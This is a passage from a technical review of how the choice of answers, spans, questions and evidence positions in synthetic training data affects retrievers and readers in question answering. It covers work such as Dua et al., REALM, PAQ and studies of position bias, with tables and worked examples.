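This may be because a reader has to choose a single answer, whereas a retriever can return passages about several candidates. In the invented example, suppose a passage mentions a chemical and a disease, and the textual evidence is twice as strong for the disease. With the random sample's prior, the weights are 60 × 1 = 60 for the chemical and 25 × 2 = 50 for the disease, so the reader chooses the chemical. It chooses the disease with the uniform prior, by 50 to 25, and with the matched prior, by 90 to 20.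 If the evidence is equal, the reader still chooses the disease with the matched prior, because diseases are the more common answer in the target data, but the uniform prior leaves the two tied.

The retriever doesn't have to make this choice, since its top 100 passages can include some about the chemical and some about the disease. It may benefit more from training on many kinds of names, so that its vectors distinguish between genes as well as between chemicals. Spider's errors with "plants" suggest that such retrievers have trouble with unfamiliar entity types. If the most frequent entities covered the fewest kinds of names, this account would also explain why they were the worst choice for the retriever.

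*Inducing Symbolic Characteristics in Neural Question-Answering Systems via Data Interventions* (Dua, 2023) provides separate evidence that question-answering models learn a prior over answers. In the earlier experiment on DROP, the additional skewed questions made the model's predictions cluster more around the number 3.

However, the account based on priors doesn't clearly explain why the most frequent entities should be much better for the reader than random ones, since the frequent entities probably have a more skewed prior over identity. Sentences about common entities may make better questions, or Wikipedia may be more likely to have passages about them.

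The matched sample also changed only part of the training data. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) reports that the open-domain version of Natural Questions has 79,168 training questions. If the researchers added their 50,000 questions to all of these, the sampled answers made up at most 39% of the total, because the training data also included BoolQ and the reader's cloze versions of Natural Questions. The reader's overall prior would then have come mostly from questions about Wikipedia, even with matched sampling. Matching the whole training set to BioASQ might have had a larger effect.

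Dua and colleagues used uniform sampling in their later experiments because the right proportions are unknown for a dataset without labelled answers. But a rough estimate doesn't take many labels. With 100 answers, the estimated share of a type that makes up 25% of the target has a standard error of only

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 0.043,

or about four percentage points. Another part of their study does use 100 labelled examples from each target dataset, so they could have tried this.

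Uniform sampling can also differ considerably from real use. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic questions with those students actually asked. Class schedules were the subject of 27.0% of the students' questions and 8.3% of the synthetic ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions concerned the academic calendar, which the synthetic set did not cover. Making the two sets the same size did not reduce the difference. These are question categories rather than answer types, but training data with evenly distributed answer types could have the same problem. Some researchers therefore adjust synthetic data to better match the target. For example, *Few-Shot Multilingual Open-Domain QA from 5 Examples* (2025) resamples its synthetic answers, which were much shorter than those people had written.

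### Missing baselines and single runs

The comparison of the four strategies does not include a system without added questions. Elsewhere in the study, DPR without added questions scores 50.41 on BioASQ, slightly more than the 50.02 it reached with uniform sampling. But the 50.41 comes from searching PubMed, whereas the experiment with the four strategies used Wikipedia. If the two scores are comparable, all four strategies harmed the retriever, uniform sampling the least.

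In a later experiment, cloze questions with uniformly sampled answers lowered DPR's Acc@100 on BioASQ from 50.41 to 48.04, which supports this less favourable reading. The early trials in which cloze questions hurt the retriever also support it.

The reader's improvement is more convincing. Without added questions, the reader scored 35.21 on BioASQ with Wikipedia passages. Random sampling lowered F1 by 1.7 points, while sampling the most frequent entities raised it by 3.0, uniform sampling by 3.9 and matched sampling by 6.1. The study also reports higher scores for the original reader, including 40.45 with PubMed passages and 45.38 in its main tables, so the choice of baseline matters here too. But uniform sampling produced a similar gain of 4.0 points in the later experiment, raising the reader's score from 45.38 to 49.41.

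Dua and colleagues report one figure for each condition and no repeated training runs, and Dua's dissertation gives the same figures. Dua and colleagues argue that the improvements are significant because most of the test sets have thousands of questions. A large test set reduces the uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not from training, where a different random starting point or a different draw of 50,000 entities could change the score. By contrast, *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (2022) combines three samples of the data with three random starting points and reports the spread over all nine runs.

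Even the uncertainty from the test questions matters for the smaller differences. Han and colleagues use a version of BioASQ with 1,956 questions. For a test set of that size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 1.6 points if they are independent. Uniform sampling beat matched sampling by 2.5 points in the retriever. The true standard error of this difference is probably smaller because both retrievers answered the same questions, but the result is still much less certain than the 10.7-point gap between uniform sampling and sampling the most frequent entities.

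The best retriever and the best reader were also never tested together, because the reader always received passages from BM25 rather than from the DPR retrievers trained on the sampled answers. The experiment therefore does not show how a uniformly trained retriever would work with a matched reader, or whether the retriever's gain over random sampling would lead to better answers.

### Uniform sampling on the other datasets

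Dua and colleagues then used uniform sampling for all seven datasets, with passages from the pooled text collections. They compared cloze questions with ordinary questions generated by a neural network for the same answers. The table gives Acc@100 for the retriever and F1 for the reader.

| Dataset | Retriever, no added data | Retriever, cloze | Retriever, written questions | Reader, no added data | Reader, cloze | Reader, written questions |
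|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 50.41 | 48.04 | 45.45 | 45.38 | 49.41 | 46.43 |
| CliCR | 23.87 | 24.88 | 23.99 | 6.13 | 7.34 | 10.56 |
| Quasar-S | 50.37 | 66.87 | 68.21 | 10.24 | 21.79 | 17.47 |
| Quasar-T | 54.77 | 53.93 | 55.57 | 34.92 | 41.99 | 44.73 |
| NewsQA | 12.54 | 18.79 | 15.22 | 18.57 | 21.20 | 12.71 |
| SearchQA | 63.03 | 52.97 | 54.77 | 34.60 | 38.80 | 37.27 |
| COLIEE | 61.47 | 60.55 | 57.80 | 46.79 | 54.17 | 62.38 |

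The cloze questions raised the reader's score on all seven datasets, by 5.4 points on average. The retriever's Acc@100 rose by 16.5 points on Quasar-S but fell on four of the seven datasets, including a 10.1-point drop on SearchQA. On average it rose by 1.4 points, but without Quasar-S it would have fallen by 1.2. Elsewhere, the study reports 73.39 as the retriever's COLIEE score without added data, which would make the loss on that dataset much larger.

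SearchQA uses Wikipedia, like the original training data, so the retriever probably had little to gain from questions based on other text. Quasar-S questions are about software, whose vocabulary is rare in Natural Questions, so the retriever had more to gain there.

These results measure the effect of adding questions, not of sampling the answers uniformly, because the researchers did not try the other three strategies on these datasets. On Quasar-S, a random sample of software terms might have helped the retriever just as much.

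### Predicting which added data will help

To predict when such data would be useful, Dua and colleagues sort target datasets by how they differ from the source. They treat the question and passages together as the input x and the answer as the output y.

| Type of shift | Inputs, P(x) | Answers given the input, P(y \| x) |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Same | Same |
| Concept shift | Same | Different |
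| Covariate shift | Different | Same |
| Full shift | Different | Different |

In their preprint, Dua and colleagues use "label shift" in a non-standard sense, to mean what the published version calls concept shift. This category isn't defined by a change in answer frequencies, so the experiment with the four sampling strategies doesn't test it.

It would take a model trained on the target dataset to compare the distributions directly. The researchers instead check how well the source model handles 100 labelled target examples. For each question q, they divide the retriever's score R for a passage c by the sum of its scores for all the passages in the sample:

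p(c) = R(q, c) / Σₖ R(q, cₖ).

They then measure the Wasserstein distance from this distribution to a uniform one, which gives every passage the same probability, and to a gold one, which puts all the probability on the correct passage. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. If the retriever's distribution is closer to the gold one than to the uniform one, they treat the inputs as matching.

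Suppose the retriever gives the correct passage a probability of 0.7 and three other passages 0.1 each. If all passages are treated as equally far apart, the distance from uniform is 0.45 and the distance from gold is 0.3, so the inputs would count as matching.

For the reader, they compute the probability of each answer in a sample and measure the distance from uniform, which is 0.29 for source questions. If the distance for the target is similar, they treat P(y | x) as matching. They don't use the distance from gold because the reader's distribution was closer to uniform even on source questions.

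The next table shows results for six datasets and omits COLIEE. The first column of numbers is the retriever's distance from uniform minus its distance from gold. The second is the reader's distance from uniform on source questions minus its distance from uniform on target questions. The gains are in the reader's F1, and "no labels" means the better of cloze and written questions.

| Dataset | Retriever | Reader | Predicted shift | Gain, no labels | Gain, eight examples |
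|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 0.62 | −0.01 | None | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| BioASQ | 0.30 | 0.18 | Concept | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Quasar-T | 0.20 | 0.17 | Concept | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| Quasar-S | −0.67 | 0.08 | Covariate | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| NewsQA | −0.20 | 0.18 | Full | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| CliCR | −0.88 | 0.24 | Full | 4.4 | 13.3 |

The last column uses training data from a different source, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The researchers gave the model eight examples from the target dataset and had it summarise a fact from each new passage in one sentence. For PubMed, the prompt presented the sentence as something a doctor said after reading the article. They discarded sentences that contained numbers or shared too few words with the passage, and turned the rest into cloze questions. In samples of 20 sentences per dataset, more than 70% were correct. Training on about 8,000 of these questions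 per dataset raised the retriever's score on all seven datasets, though only from 50.41 to 51.36 on BioASQ.

The researchers predicted that data made without target labels would help under concept or covariate shift, that full shift would require examples from the target, and that nothing would help much where there was no shift. The average gains fit the first prediction, at 8.5 points under concept or covariate shift and 3.5 under full shift. But SearchQA, which supposedly has no shift, gained 4.2 points, more than the full-shift average.

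The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. The eight-example method gained an average of about 9 points under full shift, based on the scores in the study's table, although the text says 12.1. It gained 13.4 under concept or covariate shift. Its advantage over data made without target labels was 5.5 points under full shift and 4.9 under the other two types. The study used only six datasets, and one accounts for much of the average, so the results don't establish that the type of shift determines which data will help.

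The test may also be measuring how hard the questions are for the retriever rather than a change in distribution. In all six datasets, the retriever's distances from uniform and from gold add up to between 0.99 and 1.01. If all passages are treated as equally far apart, the distance from gold is one minus the probability of the correct passage. The first step then checks whether the source retriever gives the correct passage more than about half of the probability on average. A retriever could fail this test on hard questions that resemble the source questions and pass it on easy questions that are unfamiliar. Dua and colleagues acknowledge that passing means the distributions are compatible, not that they are equal, and that the type of shift is difficult to determine.

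### Retrieved passages that contain the answer without supporting it

A high Acc@100 did not always lead to good answers. On Quasar-S, BM25 found the answer string for 83% of questions, but the original reader's F1 was only about 11. Dua and colleagues examined 50 errors from each target dataset where the answer string had been retrieved. In about 65% of these errors, the passage did not answer the question. One question asks for the name of the president's office in the White House, and the expected answer is "oval". The search returned a passage about a tunnel connecting the Oval Office to the East Wing, which contains the string but doesn't say whose office it is. In the other cases, the reader had failed to understand a suitable passage.

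The 65% is the share of the reader's errors that are false hits, not the share of all hits. Suppose a retriever finds the string for 80 out of 100 questions. If the reader answers 60 of those correctly, 65% of the other 20 is 13, so about 16% of the hits are false. If the reader answers only 10 correctly, about 46 of the other 70 are false, which is more than half of all hits. Both calculations assume that the passage supported every correct answer.

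*Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* describes this kind of measure as an upper limit on how many questions an extractive reader can answer. A reader that writes its own answers may exceed this limit by using facts it learned in training that the passages lack. On SearchQA, the best adapted reader scored 38.8 with passages, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 without them. That model scored only 32.0 on BioASQ, so passages matter more there.

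Later work uses stricter measures. *Sufficient Context* (2024) checks whether the retrieved documents contain enough information to infer the answer. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) gives a retriever credit for a relevant passage only if the passage also supports the answer, and this changed the ranking of retrievers on every test set it examined. A stricter measure could also change the ranking of the sampling strategies. Some mixes of training answers may lead a retriever to return more passages that mention the right name without supporting the answer, and Acc@100 would count those passages as successes.

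## Choosing which spans to mask or ask about in training data

In the BioASQ experiment, the researchers chose answers deliberately to compare four distributions. Most people who turn raw text into training questions aren't trying to compare distributions, but they still set an answer prior when they choose which spans to hide or ask about. In the 25-word passage about Vera Lind, a program that hides words at random will pick a function word such as "in", "a" or "where" more than a third of the time. A program that hides only names and dates can produce "Tornby" or "1931" as an answer, but never "two notebooks".

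The choice of passages and any later filtering also affect the answers. If a program picks a passage c, picks an answer a from it, writes a question and then keeps or discards the result, the share of training questions with answer a is

P_train(a) ∝ Σ_c P(c) P(a | c) P(keep | a, c).

A program that selects mostly sports articles will produce many answers that are athletes' names, even if it picks spans at random within each article. A filter that often rejects questions about quantities makes numerical answers rarer. Researchers can also control where the answers appear, for example by generating questions only about the opening of each document.

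### Masking names and dates in REALM

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained a retriever and a reader together on raw text. They hid part of a sentence, the retriever looked for helpful passages among 13 million from Wikipedia, and the reader filled the gap. Nobody had labelled which passage was the right one. If x is the sentence with the gap, y the missing words and z a passage, the system's probability for the correct words is

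p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | z, x) p(z | x),

where p(z | x) comes from the retriever and p(y | z, x) from the reader. In practice the sum covers eight candidates, one of which is an empty passage. Each training step changes the retriever's score for a passage in proportion to

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] p(z | x).

The score rises if the passage makes the correct words more likely than they are on average. An example is the sentence "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", with invented probabilities for three candidates. The overall probability of "pound" is 0.25.

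| Candidate | Retriever's probability | Probability of "pound" given the candidate | r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage on British coins | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.42 |
| Passage on British weather | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| Empty passage | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.12 |

If the missing word were "of", the reader could fill it in from grammar alone. The word's probability would be about the same with every candidate, so r(z) would be close to zero for all of them and the retriever would learn almost nothing from the sentence.

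Guu and colleagues therefore used salient span masking, which hides one name or date per sentence, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". A neural tagger finds the names and a pattern-matching rule finds the dates. The team compared this method with hiding random tokens (words or pieces of words) and random runs of consecutive tokens. The table shows results on the Natural Questions development set. Recall@5 is like Acc@100 but counts only the top five passages, and it was measured before any training on real questions. Exact match is the final score after that training.

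| What the training sentences hide | Exact match | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| No such training (the earlier system ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random tokens | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Random spans | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Names and dates | 38.2 | 38.5 |

Masking random spans instead of random tokens raised exact match by 3.0 points and recall by 1.9. Masking names and dates instead of random spans raised exact match by 2.9 points and recall by 12.4. Masking names and dates therefore seems to have helped the retriever most. The final scores may differ less because later training on real questions also adjusts how the retriever encodes a question.

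The researchers argue that salient span masking, which hides names and dates, helps because a retriever needs a consistent signal about which passages are useful. They point out that hiding names and dates had shown no clear benefit in ordinary BERT training, which has no retriever. But the answer prior could also explain part of the gain. The test answers have at most five tokens, and most answers in such datasets are names, so salient span masking makes the training answers resemble the test answers. One could separate the two explanations by hiding only names that can be inferred from the rest of the sentence. The answer types would stay the same, but the model would no longer need the retriever.

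Taking the sentences from news articles instead of Wikipedia, while still searching Wikipedia, raised the test score from 39.2 to 40.4 on Natural Questions but lowered it from 46.8 to 42.9 on CuratedTrec, a set of about 1,000 test questions from search-engine users.

### Two answer extractors in PAQ

Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *PAQ*, generated 65 million question-answer pairs from Wikipedia in four steps:

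1. A model ranks 21 million passages by how likely people are to ask about them, and the top 10 million go on to the next step.
2. An extractor picks possible answers from each passage.
3. A text-generation model writes a question for each answer.
4. A question-answering system tries to answer the question without being given the original passage. If its answer differs from the extracted one, the pair is discarded.

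One of the two extractors tried takes every named entity that the spaCy tagger finds in the passage. The other, a BERT model trained on Natural Questions, scores all spans of up to 30 tokens and keeps the best eight.

To compare the results, they used RePAQ, which finds the stored question most similar to a new one and returns its answer. An optional reranker first compares the 50 closest matches in more detail. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions validation data, with one generated question per answer.

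| | Named-entity extractor | Learned extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers extracted | 122.2 million | 76.4 million |
| Distinct questions | 65.4 million | 58.0 million |
| Pairs left after filtering | 12.0 million | 14.1 million |
| Exact match, closest question | 37.3 | 38.6 |
| Exact match, with reranker | 42.6 | 44.3 |

The learned extractor also covered more of the validation answers. With four questions per answer, its pairs contained 89.8% of those in Natural Questions and 90.9% of those in TriviaQA. Adding the named-entity pairs raised coverage only slightly, to 90.2% and 91.1%, but raised exact match with the reranker from 45.2 to 46.4.

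High coverage means that few test answers are missing from the training set, but the prior could still be badly skewed because coverage doesn't measure how often each answer occurs. For example, a training set with "1931" a million times and "Tornby" once covers both.

The accuracy gap between the extractors is small and has several possible causes. The learned extractor's question generator was trained on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while the other extractor's was trained only on Natural Questions. The learned extractor also had two million more pairs, and Lewis and colleagues found that adding filtered pairs generally improved accuracy.

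A learned extractor reproduces the answer distribution of its training set because it estimates P(a | c) from the spans that annotators marked as answers. If annotators marked many people and few common nouns, the extractor will rank "Anders Holm" above "notebooks". The limit of eight spans per passage changes this distribution, because a type of answer that always ranks ninth never appears and a passage with only three good candidates still supplies eight. The passage ranker and the filter were also trained on Natural Questions, so they probably favour its subjects and answers too. The named-entity extractor's prior depends instead on how often each name occurs in the selected passages and which categories the tagger recognises.

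The question generator also seems to have learned a shortcut. In 16% of 50 sampled questions, it misinterpreted certain kinds of answers. For the answer "109–124", the score of a lost basketball game, it wrote a question starting with "when". The researchers say this is because most combinations of digits in the passages are dates.

Lewis and colleagues also trained BART to answer questions without passages. Their results show how much a model can depend on the answers it saw in training. After training on Natural Questions alone, BART got 10.2% of test questions right when the answer, but not the question, had occurred in training. When neither had occurred, it got 0.8% right. Training on PAQ as well raised these figures to 24.4% and 9.4%. A final round on Natural Questions alone improved the overall score from 28.2% to 32.7%, but lowered the two figures to 22.2% and 7.5%. PAQ adds facts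 as well as answers, so the gain from PAQ does not come only from learning a broader range of answers.

### Difficulty, length and noise

Changing the spans also changes how hard the questions are, how long the answers are, and how many questions are faulty. In REALM, a random token may be only part of a word, while a name can be several words long. In PAQ, about 24% of the learned extractor's questions passed the filter, compared with 18% of the other extractor's.

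Filtering out faulty questions can improve accuracy far more than changing the extractor. Without the reranker, the learned extractor's unfiltered pairs gave an exact match of 21.6. A weaker filter, whose checking system sees the original passage, raised this to 28.3, and the full filter raised it to 38.6. That is a gain of 17 points, compared with a difference of 1.3 points between the two extractors. Filtering removes ambiguous questions that make sense only beside their passage, but it also changes which answers remain.

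In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to fill gaps in Wikipedia text by searching for information over several steps. Each training text has one to four gaps, chosen from salient spans that include technical terms and numbers as well as names and dates. The standard version picks the spans at random. The alternative picks difficult ones by repeatedly selecting the span with the highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the original words.

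This comparison used 40,000 training examples built for it, followed by 6,000 from HotpotQA. Choosing the hardest spans improved results on FanoutQA, whose questions need facts from about seven documents on average, but worsened them on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, whose questions need two. When training progressed from texts with one gap to texts with four, the hardest spans improved results on all three. But this order is not a reliable remedy, because in a separate comparison on randomly chosen spans, it beat mixed training in only two of four models.

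Choosing hard spans also changes the answer prior, since rare names are usually harder to predict than common ones. Wu and colleagues also kept only examples where their search system had filled every gap correctly. This probably removed many of the hardest spans and made the two training sets more alike than they would have been under the selection rules alone.

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *TriageRAG*, selected questions by whether a model fails on them. Their model writes questions about medical, scientific or computer-science texts, then tries each one four times without passages and four times with five retrieved passages. A question falls into one of four groups:

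- **Known:** the model is right at least three times out of four without passages.
- **Solved:** it needs the passages, and is right at least three times out of four with them.
- **Context failure:** the passages contain the evidence, but the model is right less often than that.
- **Retrieval failure:** the model does not know the answer and the passages lack the evidence.

Failure-based selection uses all the context failures and a fixed number of retrieval failures, and fills the rest mostly with solved questions. The main comparison is with random selection from the same questions. Another baseline, adapted from the earlier method SimRAG, keeps only questions for which the search finds the original passage. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs. The first three columns are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

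| Selection | Medicine | Science | Computer science | Computer science, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage found (SimRAG) | 63.0% | 84.9% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Random | 64.3% | 87.7% | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| Failure-based | 64.9% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 69.9% |
| Failure-based, evidence added | 63.8% | 84.8% | 61.7% | – |

With the smaller model, failure-based selection was at most 0.6 points better than random. For the last row, Varshney and Yadav put the original passage into the context of every retrieval failure, and most or all of the advantage over SimRAG disappeared. Since this changes the passages but not the questions, the main benefit came from practice with unhelpful passages. They conclude that a reader trained only on passages containing the answer learns to rely on whatever the search returns.

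This experiment varies questions and passages, but it changes the answer formats as a side effect. Short-answer questions make up 48% of the medical pool. The rest are multiple-choice questions and claims to verify, and the model already answers most of these correctly. Based on the published shares, short answers would make up about three quarters of the failure-based training set. The test questions are all multiple-choice, yes/no or yes/no/maybe, so failure-based selection moved the training formats away from the test formats.

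Selecting questions on which retrieval fails can also select bad questions. One retrieval failure came from a question about "a rare complication after renal transplantation". The expected answer was "iliac artery stenosis", although the operation has other rare complications. When Varshney and Yadav trained the retriever on retrieval failures, the share of medical questions for which it ranked the original passage in the top five fell from 48% to 34%, and accuracy on the medical tests fell from 64.8% to 59.1%.

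### Sampling by question class or by dataset

In *Domain Adaptation for Question Answering via Question Classification*, Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tried to match the types of training questions to a target dataset without labelled target answers. They sorted labelled questions from SQuAD and unlabelled questions from the target by the kind of answer required, such as a person, place, number or description. A model trained on SQuAD then answered the target questions, and they kept its high-confidence answers.

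For each training batch, they drew target questions first and then SQuAD questions of the same classes. They argued that random batches are inefficient because a batch might combine SQuAD questions about people with target questions that ask for descriptions. Their method resembles the matched sampling used for BioASQ, except that the classes come from the questions and the matching happens within every batch. But if the model is more confident about dates than about descriptions, too many of the retained target questions will ask for dates, and the SQuAD questions will match that skew.

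The complete method outperformed earlier ones on several datasets. But it also trains the model to represent answers to the same class of question similarly in both datasets, so we cannot credit the improvement to the sampling alone.

Doshi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers*, adjust how often a retriever trains on each dataset. At regular intervals, they train a temporary copy of the retriever on each dataset in turn for a few steps and measure how much it improves on labelled development questions from the target. Each dataset has a sampling score, and they raise the scores of those that help most. A softmax converts the scores into sampling probabilities. If there are two datasets with equal scores and one score rises by 1, that dataset's share grows from 50% to 73%.

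The researchers measured results with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of a retriever's first ten results. In a test with long documents in 13 languages, the method scored 5.03 points higher than the same retriever with fixed sampling weights. DoReMi, an older method for weighting datasets, improved on the fixed weights by 4.76 points. The shares of English and Chinese fell sharply, but performance in those languages dropped little, probably because they had dominated the retriever's earlier training.

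A second experiment used 32 English-language datasets. Starting from equal weights, influence-guided sampling scored 1.83 points higher than leaving the weights equal and 0.22 points lower than using weights that experts had tuned by hand. Starting from the experts' weights, it gained 0.94 points, while DoReMi gained 1.25 points with about three times the computation.

Equal weights were about two points worse than the experts' weights, whereas uniform sampling was the best of the four strategies for the BioASQ retriever. These results are compatible because the first experiment balanced datasets and the BioASQ experiment balanced answer types. Doshi and colleagues also found that similarity to the target is not enough. When they optimised for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, their method favoured both FEVER's own training data and web-search questions from MS MARCO. Each dataset has its own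 documents, question style and answers, and these experiments do not show which of these differences affected the results.

### Synthetic and real questions

The synthetic questions in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* differ from real students' questions in length and detail as well as topic. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from a Polish university faculty's documents, and 89 students at the faculty supplied 322. The synthetic questions average 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. A generated question may spell out the conditions for registering for the next semester, while a student writes "Timetable?".

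About half of the students' questions had no answer on a fixed page, often because they required personal or current information. The other 165 concerned only 53 pages or documents, and the academic calendar accounted for 25.3% of them. The synthetic questions covered 165 pages, and the most common page accounted for 5.5% of the questions.

The next table shows how often the right page was among the first five results. Vector search works like DPR, and the hybrid system adds BM25's word matching. The last row gives results for a rule that ignores the question and always returns the five pages most often needed in that set of questions.

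| Method | Synthetic questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Vector search, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Hybrid search, second database | 89.6% | 52.7% |
| Always the five most-needed pages | 23.3% | 54.5% |

On the students' questions, the rule did as well as the best retriever. The five pages were chosen using the same questions, which gave the rule an unfair advantage, but the result still shows how strong a prior over pages can be in real use. This prior doesn't show up in the synthetic questions because the generator spreads them across the documents. The synthetic questions also favour hybrid search because they are longer, which gives it more words to match.

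The researchers used both sets only for testing, so it is unknown whether training a retriever on questions with the students' frequencies would help. It might teach the retriever to return the academic calendar too often, including for questions that need one of the rarer pages. The students' questions may also be shorter than usual because people put less effort into a survey. The generator ran on its default settings, without instructions to imitate real demand.

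## Retrievers trained on evidence at the start, middle or end of documents

Training questions can be skewed towards certain parts of a document as well as towards certain pages or answers. If most of them concern the opening lines, a retriever may learn to judge documents by their openings and miss relevant text further down. Readers trained only on first-sentence answers have a similar problem, but they at least receive the whole passage, whereas they never receive a document that the retriever misses.

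### What the contrastive loss rewards

Dense retrievers, such as DPR, rank documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector, often using cosine similarity. Each document usually gets a single vector, however long it is, so training determines how much each part of the text contributes to that vector.

The usual training objective is a contrastive loss called InfoNCE, which compares the relevant document d⁺ with irrelevant ones dⱼ:

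L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ)/τ)) ].

The fraction is the probability that a softmax over the similarities assigns to the relevant document. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The irrelevant documents usually belong to other queries in the same training batch.

The loss falls whenever the relevant document's similarity to the query rises relative to the others', whatever the reason. If the evidence is always at the beginning, a vector that mostly represents the beginning will match the query better than one that represents the whole text, even though position alone doesn't distinguish documents, since they all have a beginning.

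Suppose a document's vector is a weighted average of three perpendicular unit vectors, one for each third of the text, and the query matches one of them exactly. Suppose also that there is one irrelevant document, whose similarity to the query is 0.5, and that τ is 0.05.

| Weights on the three thirds | Location of the evidence | Similarity | Probability of the relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
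| Equal | Any third | 0.58 | 82% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | First third | 0.98 | 99.99% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Last third | 0.12 | 0.05% |

If all the training evidence is in the first third of each document, the unequal weights have a lower loss than equal weights. If the evidence is spread evenly, the unequal weights fail on two questions out of three, and their average loss is about 5.0, compared with 0.2 for equal weights.

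### Early evidence in MS MARCO

Many retrievers learn from MS MARCO, whose passages are a few sentences long. In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) found that the answers in these passages were concentrated near the start, while SQuAD's were spread much more evenly. MS MARCO's annotators saw ten passages at once for each question, and the researchers suggest that this may have favoured passages with an early answer. In a previous study, annotators who saw one passage at a time selected answers from all parts of it about equally.

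Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts to remove the skew. A dense retriever trained on the original passages had an nDCG@10 of 0.373 on the original test set and 0.329 on a test set with swapped passages. After training on swapped passages, it scored 0.362 on the original set and 0.364 on the swapped one. The first retriever's score on the original test set was therefore inflated because it had learned the same skew.

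The same skew exists in whole web pages. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, examined 75,000 MS MARCO documents and found that the relevant passage starts a median of 746 characters into the document. For 1,130 queries, they moved the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced places in its document. Compared with the unchanged documents, their retriever did better when the passage came first and worse when it was anywhere else. RepLLaMA, a retriever with 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Further training on MS MARCO strengthened their own retriever's bias toward the start of documents.

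MS MARCO cannot be the only cause, however. Coelho and colleagues trained their retriever in three stages and tested it after each. It showed no preference for early text after the first stage, in which it learned to fill in missing words. The preference appeared in the second stage, when it learned to match random excerpts from the same page, before it had seen any of MS MARCO's labelled queries. The researchers suggest that the retriever picked up a convention of web writing, which puts the most representative text first. This explanation seems incomplete, because they drew the excerpts evenly from the whole page, so the start of the retriever's input was often not the start of a page.

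### Which systems resist the bias

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested dense retrievers on Re-DocRED, a dataset that links facts to the sentences that state them. They turned facts, such as where a person was born, into queries and made sure that only one sentence in the document named both the person and the answer. They then moved this sentence through the document without reordering the others. Across 250 queries, they compared the similarity between query and document at each new position with the similarity when the sentence came first.

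Every retriever preferred the evidence at the beginning. This preference was strongest in Dragon-RoBERTa and in a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. The researchers report t-statistics, which divide the average difference by its standard error. These measure how consistent a preference is, but not how often it would change which documents a search returns.

Fayyaz and colleagues also tested retrievers on pairs of documents. One document repeats the name of the person or thing at the start but lacks the answer, and the other has the evidence in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Six dense retrievers preferred the document with the answer in at most 2.4% of pairs. ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each token, did so in 7.6%, and the larger retriever ReasonIR-8B in 8.0%. This test combines position with length, repetition and irrelevant text, so it doesn't measure position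 bias alone. When they examined 60 ordinary retrieval errors, they linked 33 to long documents and only two to position.

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) left the documents unchanged and grouped the questions by where their answers occur. SQuAD-PosQ divides 92,749 SQuAD questions into six groups, from those whose answers start in the first 100 characters to those whose answers start after the first 500. FineWeb-PosQ uses 13,902 web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, and a language model wrote questions about the beginning, middle and end of each. The table gives nDCG@10 from the preprint, *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025).

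| System | SQuAD-PosQ, first 100 characters | SQuAD-PosQ, after 500 | FineWeb-PosQ, beginning | FineWeb-PosQ, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.821 |
| bge-m3, one vector per document | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.886 | 0.804 |
| bge-m3, one vector per token | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.921 | 0.867 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.643 |
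| voyage-3-large | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

BM25 ignores word order, so position can't affect it directly. Its scores were stable, which suggests that questions about later text are not much harder in themselves. Rerankers read the query and a document together, and all three that Zeng and colleagues tested were stable. But they are too slow to search a large collection, so in practice they only reorder what a faster retriever has found. Among the dense retrievers, NV-Embed-v2 and voyage-3-large were least affected by the position of the evidence.

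Rerankers that read the query and document together can still be unstable. In Hofstätter and colleagues' experiment, a reranker trained on the original MS MARCO passages scored 0.432 on original passages and 0.395 on swapped ones, while one trained on swapped passages scored 0.416 and 0.415, respectively. The newer rerankers may be stable partly because of their training data.

To summarise such results in one number, Zeng and colleagues introduced the Position Sensitivity Index,

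PSI = 1 − min(s) / max(s),
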